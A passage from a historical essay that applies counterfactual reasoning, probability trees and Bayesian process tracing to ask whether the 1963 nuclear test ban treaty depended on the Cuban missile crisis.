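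The historian Niall Ferguson proposed a different restriction, limiting counterfactuals to alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. An American air strike on Cuba in October 1962 would qualify, since Kennedy's advisers discussed it at length. Lebow objects that the rule excludes every accident and impulse, along with decisions by leaders who did not dare write down what they thought. It would also exclude Reagan's death in 1981, although he very nearly died that year.

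### Why long counterfactuals fail

Lebow thinks that even a realistic antecedent rarely supports a confident conclusion about events much later, for three reasons. One is compound probability. He imagines someone claiming that neither world war would have happened if Mozart had lived to sixty-five. Mozart would have had to survive and develop a new style, other artists would have had to adopt it, romanticism would have had to lose influence, and the change in the arts would have had to weaken nationalism. If each of these five steps has a probability of 0.5, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. For eight steps, it is about 0.004.

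These figures depend heavily on how reliable each step is. At 0.9 a step, five steps have a combined probability of 0.59 and eight have 0.43. The calculation also covers only one route to the outcome. A Europe without the world wars could have come about in many ways that didn't involve Mozart, and its total probability is the sum over all the routes. Lebow therefore asks authors to say whether they are predicting one specific world, a set of worlds that share some feature, or any world other than the real one. Someone who thinks a test ban would have come without the missile crisis is predicting a set of worlds and may count several routes, but still has to make each one believable.

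Interconnectedness is another problem, because changing one event may affect more than the author intended. Richard Nixon lost the 1960 presidential election by a tiny margin, so it is easy to imagine him as president during the missile crisis. He was more hawkish than Kennedy and would not have had Robert McNamara as defence secretary to argue for restraint, so he would probably have bombed the missile sites. But for the same reasons, he might well have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961, when Cuban exiles backed by the United States tried to overthrow Fidel Castro. If those forces had removed Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to, so there would have been no missile crisis.

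The Bay of Pigs story is itself a counterfactual, so it deserves the same scepticism. If, for illustration, Nixon had a 0.6 probability of sending troops, and troops had a 0.7 probability of removing Castro, the probability of American troops removing him would be 0.42. There would still be a better than even chance that he was in power in 1962. The objection therefore weakens the claim about the air strike but does not refute it.

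An author can also reduce the problem by changing a later event. If Kennedy had died in September 1962, Lyndon Johnson would have become president with Soviet missiles already on their way to Cuba. This change comes too late to affect the Bay of Pigs, but it no longer tests the effect of a hawkish president with hawkish advisers, because Johnson would have inherited Kennedy's cabinet, including McNamara.

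Even if a change produces the expected result, later events may undo it. A second-order counterfactual is a later development in the imagined world that returns history to its actual course. Lebow takes an example from the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker on the Spanish Armada of 1588. They think the Spanish might have landed in England with better communication, different decisions by commanders or better weather. Once ashore, they argue, the army would almost certainly have conquered the country. But Philip II's successor, Philip III, was a much less capable ruler, and the empire was already too large. They expect that the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon.

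Whether history would then have returned to its course depends on which outcome we consider. England might have been independent again within a generation, but even a short occupation could have had lasting effects on its religion or its colonies. An author who uses second-order counterfactuals to show that a change would not have mattered has to say which outcome would have recovered and give a mechanism as specific as a weak king and an overstretched empire. Otherwise anyone can protect a favourite theory by saying that things would have turned out the same.

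### Lebow's eight criteria

Lebow proposes the following criteria for plausible-world counterfactuals.

1. Clarity: define the antecedent, the consequent and the principles linking them, and state what conditions the antecedent needs.
2. Cotenability: the antecedent must not undermine the principles that link it to the consequent.
3. Enabling changes: if the antecedent requires other changes to make it possible, they must not undermine it.
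4. Historical consistency: change as little as possible, but remember that several small, realistic changes can be better than a single unrealistic one.
5. Theoretical consistency: name the theories, findings and assumptions behind the argument.
6. The conjunction fallacy: remember that every extra step makes the whole chain less probable.
7. Interconnectedness: consider what else the antecedent would change, and how those changes would affect the consequent.
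8. Second-order counterfactuals: identify the likeliest way that later events could undo the consequent.

He uses the Black Death to show why historians need to state a counterfactual's conditions. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures could have saved many lives in the fourteenth century. But townspeople would have had to believe that human action could affect the spread of disease, and their governments would have needed the power to stop trade over the objections of rich merchants. Neither condition was realistic at the time.

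Lebow took four of the criteria from Tetlock and Belkin's list, sometimes with changes, and a fifth, on the conjunction fallacy, from a later proposal by Tetlock. He left out statistical consistency and projectability. He admits that his criteria can only help weed out poor counterfactuals, not confirm good ones. They are good at catching careless arguments, but a careful author with a mistaken view of Soviet behaviour could satisfy all eight. Dropping projectability is therefore a loss, as some of Lebow's own research on the missile crisis shows.

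### Testing a counterfactual about Khrushchev's missiles

Kennedy believed that he had looked weak to Khrushchev, and that a firmer stand at the Bay of Pigs or over Berlin would have kept the missiles out of Cuba. His response also depended on his reasoning that if he let the missiles stay, Khrushchev would mount a more serious challenge in Berlin. After the crisis, the belief that greater firmness would have prevented it became conventional wisdom. Lebow says there was no evidence for this belief, and that it influenced later decisions, including the American intervention in Vietnam.

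Lebow and Stein could test this belief because its connecting principle concerned what one man thought. If Khrushchev acted because he considered Kennedy weak, Soviet documents and the memories of Soviet officials should contain signs of it. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era suggested instead that Khrushchev overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He believed that Kennedy was preparing to invade Cuba, and he sent the missiles to deter the invasion. He sent them in secret because he thought Kennedy would use the navy to stop any ships carrying them. On this evidence, a tougher Kennedy might have made Khrushchev more anxious to protect Cuba.

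The secrecy is weaker evidence than it looks, because Khrushchev could have expected Kennedy to stop missiles at sea but accept them once they were in place. Lebow and Stein also found no hard evidence about the motives for some of the main decisions, despite searching archives in four countries and interviewing former officials. They suspect that Khrushchev was never clear about which of his aims mattered most, and he told different officials what he thought they wanted to hear. So the test seriously damaged the conventional claim but didn't establish what would have stopped Khrushchev from sending the missiles. If his main motive was fear of an invasion, a believable American promise in early 1962 to leave Cuba alone might have stopped him, and might also have made a test ban easier to negotiate.

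## A world without the missile crisis, step by step

There are at least three ways the missile crisis might not have happened, and each would have had different consequences. Khrushchev might never have decided to send missiles to Cuba. He might have sent them, then quietly withdrawn them in September after a private American warning. Or the Americans might not have noticed the missiles until he announced them.

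### Choosing the antecedent

Late detection requires the smallest change to history. An American U-2 photographed the missile sites in mid-October, and a few more weeks of cloud or caution about flights would have been enough to miss them. Caution was a real possibility because a U-2 on a joint American and Taiwanese mission had disappeared over China on 8 September. Naftali and Zelikow (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings*, say this loss reopened the argument in Washington about how much risk to accept to watch Cuba.

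But the missiles would still have been there. Khrushchev planned to finish installing them in October and tell Kennedy after the congressional elections of 6 November, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. A researcher interviewed by HistoryNet says Khrushchev then meant to appear at the United Nations and demand negotiations over Berlin, Laos and the test ban, with war as the alternative. Late detection would therefore have led to a different missile crisis, with the missiles ready to fire and the test ban among Khrushchev's demands, so this scenario can't show whether the treaty depended on a missile crisis.

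The quiet withdrawal scenario has a similar defect and requires more changes to history. The Americans would have had to learn about the missiles a month earlier and keep the secret during an election campaign, and Khrushchev would have had to give way. He did not do so when Kennedy warned him publicly in September. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), his letter of 28 September, he called the warning "an inconceivable step" and wrote that any attempt to stop or sink Soviet ships would be the beginning of war. A private warning would have been easier to obey, so his response doesn't prove that one would have failed. But if a private warning had worked, the two leaders would have been through a secret crisis, and they might have drawn from it some of the lessons credited to the October crisis in the popular argument.

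A world in which Khrushchev never decides to send the missiles requires only one man to change his mind. He later traced the idea to a visit to Bulgaria in May 1962 and said he discussed it several times with his colleagues before they agreed. Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, warns that Khrushchev told the story from memory and as he wanted people to remember it. According to Weapons and Warfare, Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's closest friend in the leadership, urged him to drop the plan because the Americans would discover the deployment while it was under way and a crisis would follow.

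In this counterfactual, Mikoyan wins the argument at the end of May 1962. The Soviet Union still sends Cuba soldiers, aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles, but no nuclear weapons. The change comes five months before the crisis, which gives history longer to diverge. Very little would have changed on the American side by mid-October, because Kennedy did not know about the missiles until then. He would have made the same offers at Geneva in August and faced the same Republican complaints about Soviet arms in Cuba in September. Soviet behavior is harder to predict. Khrushchev made every threat and offer after May while expecting to have missiles in Cuba by November, and we can't assume he would have made the same ones without them.

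### Choosing the consequent

"There would still have been a treaty" needs to be just as definite. It could mean any of the following.

- The same treaty by the end of August 1963, with the same three environments, no inspectors and no limit on underground tests.
- Any atmospheric ban by October 1964, when Khrushchev fell. This means a legally binding agreement among the three powers to stop testing in the atmosphere, even if it also restricts underground tests.
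- Any such ban by the end of 1970.

Parallel promises like the moratorium of 1958 would not count under any of these, since the popular argument is about binding limits.

### What the two leaders were bargaining over

In the weeks before the crisis, private bargaining over the test ban was further along than one could tell from the speeches at Geneva. Dean had told the Geneva committee in August that the United States would not accept an uninspected moratorium on underground tests. But on 18 September the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador and apparently mentioned a six-month pause. Khrushchev treated this as agreement in principle and asked for five years.

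Kennedy discussed the reply with two former ambassadors to Moscow, Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, and secretly recorded the conversation. Naftali and Zelikow published it as *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. Thompson thought the Soviets would accept three years and doubted that they would go below two and a half. Kennedy confirmed that his brother had spoken of six months. He saw nothing wrong with six months, but he didn't see "much advantage to us" in three years without policing. So about two weeks before the crisis, the two sides were still apart, with six months on the American side and perhaps two and a half years on the Soviet side.

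Khrushchev had also made a new offer to allow two or three unmanned seismic stations on the territory of each nuclear power as part of a comprehensive ban. British scientists had suggested using such stations to record underground tremors. Thompson thought that stations sending constant radio readings would give some added assurance. Bohlen replied that no reading could distinguish certain natural events from explosions, so someone would still have to visit the site. The stations could not have replaced inspectors in a permanent treaty, but they might have made a moratorium of a year or two easier for Kennedy to defend.

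Under Khrushchev's terms, if the powers had not agreed on underground tests after five years and the Americans resumed them, the Soviet Union would consider itself free to test in the atmosphere again. Bohlen pointed out that this would make the whole atmospheric ban conditional. A compromise along these lines would have counted as a ban by October 1964, but it could have collapsed before the end of the decade.

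The testing timetable also favoured an agreement in 1963. In early September 1962 the Americans had nine tests left in their Pacific series, and they held the last on 4 November. A Soviet series, also under way, ended in December. Kennedy had proposed a serious effort to reach an agreement by 1 January 1963, and Khrushchev answered that he would not keep Kennedy waiting. With or without the missile crisis, both governments would have started 1963 with a lot of new data and less immediate need for more atmospheric tests.

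### Would there have been a crisis over Berlin instead?

Berlin is the hardest part of the counterfactual, because Khrushchev had more or less announced a confrontation there for late 1962. Since 1958 he had demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, which lay inside communist East Germany. If they stayed, he said, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes into the city. On 6 September 1962 he told Stewart Udall, the American interior secretary, that he would do nothing until November, out of respect for Kennedy, and would then make the president choose between war and a treaty. Kennedy expected the confrontation, and Time magazine wrote that autumn that few diplomatic crises had been "so well advertised in advance".

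Khrushchev's record suggests more caution. His first ultimatum, in November 1958, gave the West six months, and he let the deadline pass. In July 1961 he told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that he would sign the treaty even if the United States objected, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). A year later he still had not signed it.

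In January 1962 an American journalist told Khrushchev's son-in-law, Alexei Adzhubei, that he did not expect a treaty for a long time. In Adzhubei's account, published by the National Security Archive (2022), the journalist compared Berlin to a callus on a disliked neighbour's foot, which one can always step on and then apologise. In September, Bohlen and Thompson thought Khrushchev was probably making threats to prepare for more talks, although Bohlen suspected that Khrushchev really believed the Americans would not fight.

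Khrushchev made all his threats that autumn while expecting to have missiles in Cuba. Time reported a theory in Washington that he meant to use them for nuclear blackmail and then order the West out of Berlin. If that was the plan, without the missiles he would have had much less leverage in November and might have been less threatening in September. If he instead sent them mainly to protect Cuba, as Lebow and Stein's evidence suggests, his plans for Berlin did not depend on them, and a confrontation there was more likely to go ahead even without them. Any estimate of the risk over Berlin without the missiles therefore depends on why he sent them, which nobody has established.

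A 0.4 chance of a serious Berlin crisis between late 1962 and October 1964 seems a fair guess. Khrushchev had repeated his threat over Berlin too often for a very low figure, but a high one is also hard to justify, because he had repeatedly backed down and would have had no missiles in Cuba.

A crisis over Berlin would more likely have blocked a test ban than produced one. The Soviet Union had resumed testing during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The dispute was also harder to settle than the one over Cuba, which Khrushchev could end by removing weapons that had only just arrived. In Berlin he wanted Western garrisons to leave after being there since 1945, and Kennedy could not have agreed without a quarrel with West Germany. In his letter, Khrushchev described the nationality of the troops as the only remaining difference and suggested replacing them with United Nations forces, but their nationality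 was most of what the dispute was about. The dispute could easily have lasted for months and spoiled other negotiations without ever frightening the leaders as much as the events of October 1962 did.

However, a crisis over Berlin might have led to a test ban even without one over Cuba. Soviet fighters were flying within 200 or 300 yards of airliners on the routes to West Berlin. Bohlen suggested sending fighter escorts the next time this happened, but Kennedy preferred to wait. If an airliner had crashed or fighters had exchanged fire, Kennedy and Khrushchev might have come close to war, settled by private letter and then looked for an agreement to sign. This would be a second-order counterfactual, in which events take a different path to the same outcome. A ban reached this way would show that the crisis did not have to be over Cuba, but it would still support the popular belief that a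 nuclear scare helps to produce agreements.

Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of possible Berlin crises would have gone this way, with a 0.5 chance of a ban by October 1964, and that the rest would have dragged on, with a 0.1 chance. The average chance of a ban after a Berlin crisis would then be 0.2.

### Kennedy's position and Khrushchev's

Without the missile crisis, Kennedy would probably have been weaker at home, because he would have entered 1963 without having forced Khrushchev to retreat. Republican leaders had already begun a campaign for tougher action against Cuba in September 1962, as soon as he asked Congress for authority to call up reservists. But some of his critics would have been weaker too, because their warnings of nuclear missiles in Cuba would have been wrong. On balance, he would have been less likely to risk an uninspected moratorium. His weakness at home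 would have mattered less for the partial ban, which he had already offered in public.

The effect on Khrushchev is harder to judge. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that Khrushchev wanted the missiles as a "cheap" way to threaten American cities. In *Breaking with Moscow*, the extract published in Time, he also reports Khrushchev saying that Kennedy lacked the backbone to face a serious challenge, which conflicts with the evidence that Khrushchev overestimated Kennedy's resolve. Without the missiles in Cuba, the Soviet Union would still have been well behind in long-range weapons. Khrushchev could have responded by testing more warheads or by seeking an agreement that slowed the Americans down. If he sought an agreement, he would have had a reason to keep demanding an end to underground tests.

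A comprehensive ban would not have been achievable with or without the crisis. Burr and Montford quote Khrushchev, who later explained that foreign inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Missiles in Cuba would not have changed what inspectors could see on Soviet territory, and the failed attempt to put them there gave him no reason to let inspectors in.

After his public retreat in October 1962, Khrushchev needed a success, and a treaty with the Americans could show that his policy of peaceful coexistence achieved something. Without the retreat, he would have had less need for a success in 1963. This is probably the best reason to think the crisis made a partial ban more attractive to him, and it has little to do with fear of nuclear war. But he might have needed a success anyway, since a third Berlin deadline was about to pass and his quarrel with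 China was getting worse.

### A probability tree

Some of these considerations make a ban without the missile crisis more likely and others make it less likely, so a probability tree helps to keep track of them. The tree has one branch with a Berlin crisis and one without, each with an estimated chance of an atmospheric ban by October 1964. The figures are illustrative.

| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of a ban in it | Product |
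|---|---|---|---|
| A Berlin crisis | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| No Berlin crisis | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Either | 1.0 | | 0.38 |

The 0.5 is the most important guess and the least certain. Someone impressed by the private bargaining of September and the end of both test series could raise it to 0.8, which gives a total of 0.56. Someone who thinks four years of failure are stronger evidence than one friendly passage in a letter could lower it to 0.3, which gives 0.26.

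Changing the chance of a Berlin crisis matters less. If that chance is 0.2, the total chance of a ban is 0.44, and if it is 0.7, the total is 0.29. The effect of a Berlin crisis matters about as much as whether it happened. If such a crisis had usually led to a ban, as the Cuban crisis did, with a probability of 0.6, the total would be 0.54.

To find out how much difference the missile crisis made, we also need the chance of a ban in the actual world, as of the end of October 1962. That chance was below 1, even though the treaty did happen, because Khrushchev went on refusing a partial ban until late the next spring. Judea Pearl's probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a cause, given that both happened. If we assume the chance of a ban was 0.8 in the actual world, and use 0.38 for the chance without the crisis, the probability of necessity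 is 1 − 0.38/0.8, or 0.525.

Of a hundred imagined versions of 1962, 80 lead to a ban by October 1964 if the missile crisis happens in all of them, and 38 do if it happens in none. If those 38 are all among the 80, the crisis made the difference in the other 42, a share of 42/80, or 0.525.

This assumption, called monotonicity, is that the crisis never prevents a ban that would otherwise have come. It is doubtful, because crises had already damaged the test ban talks in 1960 and 1961. In some versions of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev might have been heading for a compromise on the moratorium until the missiles destroyed what trust they had. If the crisis prevented as many bans as these figures allow, only 18 versions would have a ban both with and without it. The crisis would then have been necessary for the ban in the other 62 of the 80, a probability of necessity of 0.775. Allowing for the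 possibility that the crisis prevented some bans therefore raises the probability that it was necessary for the one that was signed.

The formula also assumes that 0.38 describes the world of 1962 with only the missile decision changed. Suppose we got that figure by imagining a more cautious Khrushchev. He would be less likely to send missiles and perhaps also more likely to sign a treaty, so part of the difference between 0.38 and 0.8 would be due to his character rather than the crisis, a problem statisticians call confounding. Having Mikoyan persuade the same Khrushchev is meant to avoid this, but it can't do so completely, because a leader who listens to Mikoyan about Cuba might also listen to him about other things. Lewis's doubt about hidden facts behind chance outcomes applies here too.

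The result is only as good as the guesses behind it. If the tree's total is 0.26, the probability of necessity is 0.675, and if the total is 0.56, it is 0.3. In further illustrative figures, choosing a different consequent changes the probability at least as much.

| Consequent | Chance without the crisis | Chance with the crisis | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same treaty by August 1963 | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
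| Any atmospheric ban by October 1964 | 0.38 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| Any such ban by 1970 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The figures without the missile crisis come from the same two branches. With a Berlin crisis, the assumed chance is 0.05 for the same treaty by August 1963 and 0.6 for a ban by 1970. Without a Berlin crisis, the assumed chances are 0.2 and 0.8.

### Is such a world impossible to predict?

Lebow would object to this exercise. Without the missile crisis, he writes, "the course of future superpower relations, benign or malign, is impossible to predict". He was criticising Mueller for holding too much of history fixed. The tree avoids that mistake by letting Berlin and the leaders' positions change, but the objection still applies. A different autumn in 1962 would have changed appointments, meetings and travel plans all over the world, and Kennedy might not have been in Dallas on 22 November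 1963. Any of these changes could have led to a quarrel or an opening that the tree doesn't include.

Taken literally, though, Lebow's remark undermines the popular argument just as much. The claim that there would have been no treaty without the crisis is also a prediction about superpower relations in a world without the crisis. If those relations could have been benign, the superpowers could have agreed to a test ban.

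Lebow is also less strict in practice. In the same article he says that the effects of many changes, perhaps most, fade over time. He and the political scientist George Breslauer imagined other American and Soviet leaders in the last years of the Cold War and worked out how they would have dealt with each other. They found a range of possibilities, like the one in the tree, in which different strategies could have sped up, slowed or derailed the settlement.

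Another of his examples suggests that we can make a useful estimate even when the details are unpredictable. The historian Jay Winter used life insurance records to work out how many British men of each age would have died between 1914 and 1918 if there had been no war. He could do this without knowing what would have happened to any particular soldier. Similarly, we don't need to know who would have proposed a test ban or in which city, as long as enough of the possible histories contain one. But Winter had years of mortality records for large numbers of people. For the test ban we have only a few failed negotiations among the same three governments, so our estimate has to cover a wide range.

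The objection affects the three consequents differently. The more unpredictable the world is, the less likely negotiators were to reach the same terms by the same summer. We can therefore be fairly confident that the treaty of August 1963 would not have come on schedule without the crisis. But the same is true of almost any detailed event that follows a large change, so this is little evidence of the crisis's importance. A ban by 1970 could have come about in many more ways, but its likelihood is hard to estimate because it depends on years of bargaining between leaders who had not yet taken office. We can infer almost nothing from the letters of September 1962 about what Brezhnev or Nixon would have signed.

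The estimate for an atmospheric ban by October 1964 holds up best against the objection, though only as a rough probability. It covers only two years and mostly the same people, who had just put their positions in writing and could have reached a ban by more than one route. These figures make a ban without the crisis somewhat less likely than not, but the range of 0.26 to 0.56 includes even odds. Narrowing that range depends mainly on whether Khrushchev would have dropped his demand for a long moratorium on underground tests if he had never had to remove missiles from Cuba.

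## Testing the claim against the record of 1962 and 1963

Khrushchev gave up his demand for a halt to underground tests sometime between September 1962 and July 1963, and the documents from those months are the best evidence of why he did it. Political scientists use the term process tracing for testing a causal claim against evidence of how the outcome came about in a single case.

Clarke, in *Process Tracing*, cites Henry Brady's study of the 2000 presidential election in Florida. Television networks announced that Al Gore had won the state twelve minutes before polls closed in ten western counties, which favoured George W. Bush. A statistical study by John Lott had estimated that premature reports cut Bush's lead by at least 7,500 votes. Brady instead checked each step by which the announcement could have lost Bush a vote. About 379,000 people in those counties meant to vote. At most 4,200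 of them had not yet done so, at most 840 of these heard the announcement, and at most 560 of those supported Bush. Brady concluded that no more than 56 of them stayed at home because of it. Lott's estimate also included the effect of an earlier false report that the polls were closed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the example shows that a cause that seems important can turn out to have had little effect when each step is checked, and the same might be true of the missile crisis.

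### Four tests and Bayes' rule

Stephen Van Evera divided tests of evidence into four kinds. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) distinguishes them by what passing or failing each one would show about a claim.

- Straw-in-the-wind: passing slightly favours the hypothesis and failing slightly weakens it.
- Hoop: failing eliminates the hypothesis, but passing only keeps it alive. A murder suspect must have been in town that night, and so were many innocent people.
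- Smoking-gun: passing confirms the hypothesis, but failing weakens it only somewhat. Few murderers let anyone see them holding the weapon.
- Doubly decisive: passing confirms the hypothesis and eliminates its rivals, and failing eliminates it.

Collier warns against taking these categories rigidly, since researchers can seldom rule out a hypothesis for good. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, adds that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. For example, if women in the Indian state of Kerala have relatively high status, they should also have relatively high rates of literacy and survival. Poor regions seldom do well on either measure, so Kerala's good results strongly support the claim about women's status, even though they only pass a hoop test.

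Bayes' rule turns these categories into numbers. It starts from the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a new piece of evidence. It then needs the probability of finding that evidence if the hypothesis is true and the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these two divided by the second. Written in odds, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

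A hypothesis with a probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1. Evidence that is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises the odds to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. Here are the four tests with illustrative figures.

| Test | Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio if the evidence turns up | Ratio if it does not |
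|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking-gun | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |

Mahoney's point about Kerala concerns the third column. If only one poor region in five had such results, the 0.6 in the hoop row would become 0.2, and passing the hoop test would multiply the odds by almost 5 instead of 1.6.

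Evidence can fit a hypothesis without supporting it. A letter in which Khrushchev writes warmly about peace fits the hypothesis that the crisis changed him. But if he would have been just as likely to write it without the crisis, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the letter doesn't change the odds of the hypothesis.

### What each explanation predicts

Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, advise researchers to write down what each rival explanation predicts before they collect any evidence. Researchers studying the test ban can't do this blind, because they already know the outcome. Writing the predictions down still helps, because it is harder to call a document strong support for one explanation after admitting that a rival explanation also predicts it.

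| Explanation | What we should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of nuclear war | New terms within weeks of October, and private papers that give Cuba as the reason | Unchanged terms while the memory was fresh |
| Trust that grew slowly after the crisis | Rising confidence between the leaders, through contacts that the crisis started | Contacts older than the crisis, or rising suspicion |
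| The Soviet quarrel with China | Soviet terms that soften as the quarrel worsens, and Soviet officials who describe the ban as a weapon against Beijing | A concession made while Moscow still hoped for a reconciliation |
| Deadlock over inspections | An attempt at a comprehensive ban, its failure, and then a partial ban as the best that was left | A partial ban accepted while a deal on inspections was within reach |

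The political scientist Sherry Zaks pointed out in 2017 that rival explanations need not exclude one another, and the explanations for the test ban do not. Khrushchev could have been frightened in October, failed to get a comprehensive ban in the winter and broken with Mao for good in the spring, and all three could have moved him toward the treaty. Evidence about China therefore counts against the crisis as a cause only if it makes it more likely that the treaty would have come without the crisis.

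The simple form of Bayes' rule requires two mutually exclusive claims, and the popular argument provides them. Without the missile crisis, either there would have been no atmospheric ban by October 1964, or there would have been one anyway.

### The October letters and the December offer

In a letter on 27 October, Khrushchev demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey and suggested that a settlement over Cuba would make it easier to agree on ending nuclear tests. When he agreed the next day to remove the missiles from Cuba, he also wrote of general disarmament and other ways to relax tension. Kennedy replied the same day. According to a note by the Office of the Historian, he hoped for real progress "as we step back from danger" and gave priority to the questions of nuclear proliferation and a test ban.

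The crisis explanation passes a hoop test, since it would be in doubt if neither leader had thought about arms control at such a moment. But the test was easy to pass. Earlier that month, before he knew about the missiles, Kennedy had told Khrushchev that they were "nearer to agreement on this issue than on others", so he would probably have raised the test ban in any friendly letter. Both men also had immediate reasons to talk about larger agreements, since Khrushchev wanted his retreat to look like statesmanship and Kennedy wanted him to complete the retreat.

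Talks in November brought nothing new. On the 30th, Anastas Mikoyan raised the idea of sealed automatic seismic stations with Dean Rusk, much as Khrushchev had done in September, and Rusk again refused to rely on them.

On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. His government had refused all compulsory inspection since late 1961. The concession came less than eight weeks after the crisis, about when a frightened leader might make one, and it is the best single piece of evidence for the fear explanation.

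Khrushchev's inspection offer is weaker evidence than it first looks, because the Soviet government had made it before. Burr and Montford include a CIA summary from August 1960 which records that the Soviets had offered three inspections a year that July. The crisis may have brought Khrushchev back to his earlier position, but it did not take him beyond it. He was also still asking for a comprehensive ban, and wrote, in a line quoted by the history website Realtime1960s, that it was time to end nuclear tests "once and for all". The 1963 treaty involved no inspections, so this concession was not the one that produced it.

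Khrushchev gave a different reason for the offer. He said that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told Vasily Kuznetsov on 30 October that Washington would be satisfied with two to four inspections. Dean denied it. In his account, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Kuznetsov asked whether the Americans could accept two or three inspections by invitation. Dean answered "emphatically no", but added that the United States would be reasonable if the Soviet side accepted obligatory inspection in principle.

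Neither Khrushchev nor Dean was a neutral witness. Khrushchev could put pressure on Kennedy by claiming that he was only accepting an American proposal, and the claim also protected him from colleagues who disliked inspections. By February Dean was defending himself against the charge of misleading the Soviet government. His interpreter supported him, but no American record of the conversation exists. If Khrushchev sincerely believed that the number was agreed, he made part of his concession because he misunderstood the American terms. Fear of war might still have made him want a deal, but it would explain less of the offer.

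Kennedy's reply of 28 December is a better sign that the October crisis had affected him. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, which the White House released in January 1963, he wrote that perhaps only those who control nuclear weapons "fully realize the awful devastation their use would bring". In a New Year message two days later, *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev and Brezhnev (1962) recalled the disaster that compromise had averted and called for energetic efforts on problems that could cause new crises. Such greetings are easy to send, so they are weak evidence, but they do show that both governments thought a reference to the danger would be welcome.

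### Eight months of refusal

The two sides met in New York in late January 1963 and could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted eight to ten, down from its earlier demand for twelve to twenty, and Kennedy had authorised the head of his arms control agency, William Foster, to settle for five. The Soviet delegates would not discuss any number above three. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Khrushchev had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three, believing this would be enough, and he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

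On 6 March he told the British ambassador, Humphrey Trevelyan, that he would not add a single inspection. He had new reason to worry about espionage, because the KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an intelligence officer who had told the Americans and the British a great deal about Soviet nuclear forces. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, says he hinted in April that he might withdraw even the offer of two or three. It also mentions a belief that the West would now accept thirty inspections over several years, or slightly more than four a year, though the State Department said that nobody had discussed a specific number with him.

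If that belief was correct, the two sides differed by one or two inspections a year. Two leaders who wanted almost any agreement after coming close to nuclear war should have been able to split the difference. Burr and Montford doubt that compromising on the number would have been enough, because the governments also disagreed about how inspections would work. Even so, the record of that spring does not fit well with the idea that fear had made the leaders eager to settle.

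Khrushchev's response to the partial ban is harder to reconcile with the fear explanation. The ban required no inspectors, yet he kept refusing it for more than eight months after the crisis ended, until his speech of 2 July. Fear should have been strongest in November, so if it was his motive, he had good reason to accept the simpler treaty that winter, while the Americans were still relieved and grateful.

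A defender of the fear explanation can say that Khrushchev tried for a comprehensive ban in December because it would also have stopped American underground tests, and that it made sense to fall back on a partial ban only after that attempt failed. This accounts well for the delay until March, but it makes the deadlock over inspections a necessary part of the explanation. It also leaves unexplained another three months or so in which a comprehensive ban had almost no chance and Khrushchev still did not accept a partial one.

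There was also little movement on the American side that winter. When Kennedy's senior advisers met on 17 April, conservatives in both parties were attacking his terms as too soft on verification, which would be surprising if victory over Cuba had given him more freedom to negotiate. The advisers kept working on a comprehensive ban because they saw no alternative.

### Norman Cousins and the case for slow trust

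The crisis may have led to the treaty slowly. On this account, Kennedy and Khrushchev came out of October 1962 with some confidence in each other's good sense and a habit of writing to each other, and these took until the following summer to produce a treaty. Each step in this chain of causes needs its own evidence.

The best-documented links involve Norman Cousins, editor of *Saturday Review* and co-chair of SANE, an American organisation that campaigned against nuclear testing. Pope John XXIII had asked him to see Khrushchev about relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin. Cousins visited Kennedy in November 1962, before his trip, and Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the administration wanted peaceful relations and a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked alone for more than three hours in December. Khrushchev sent his offer of inspections five days later.

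Kennedy sent Cousins back in the spring, after the talks had broken down. In April Cousins spent six hours with an angry and suspicious Khrushchev at his country retreat. By the end Khrushchev was willing to call the quarrel over numbers an honest misunderstanding, but he said the next move was up to Kennedy. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech that would change the whole setting of the negotiations, and wrote a draft for Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter.

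Much of what we know about Khrushchev's words in these meetings comes from a memoir that Cousins published in 1972, when neither leader was alive to correct it, and he had an obvious interest in making his mission seem important. But some evidence of his influence does not depend on his memory. Burr and Montford note that Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June contained some of Cousins's own language, including the phrase about making the world "safe for diversity". The shared wording would otherwise be an odd coincidence, so it comes close to smoking-gun evidence that Cousins helped to shape the speech, though it is not evidence for any other link in the causal chain.

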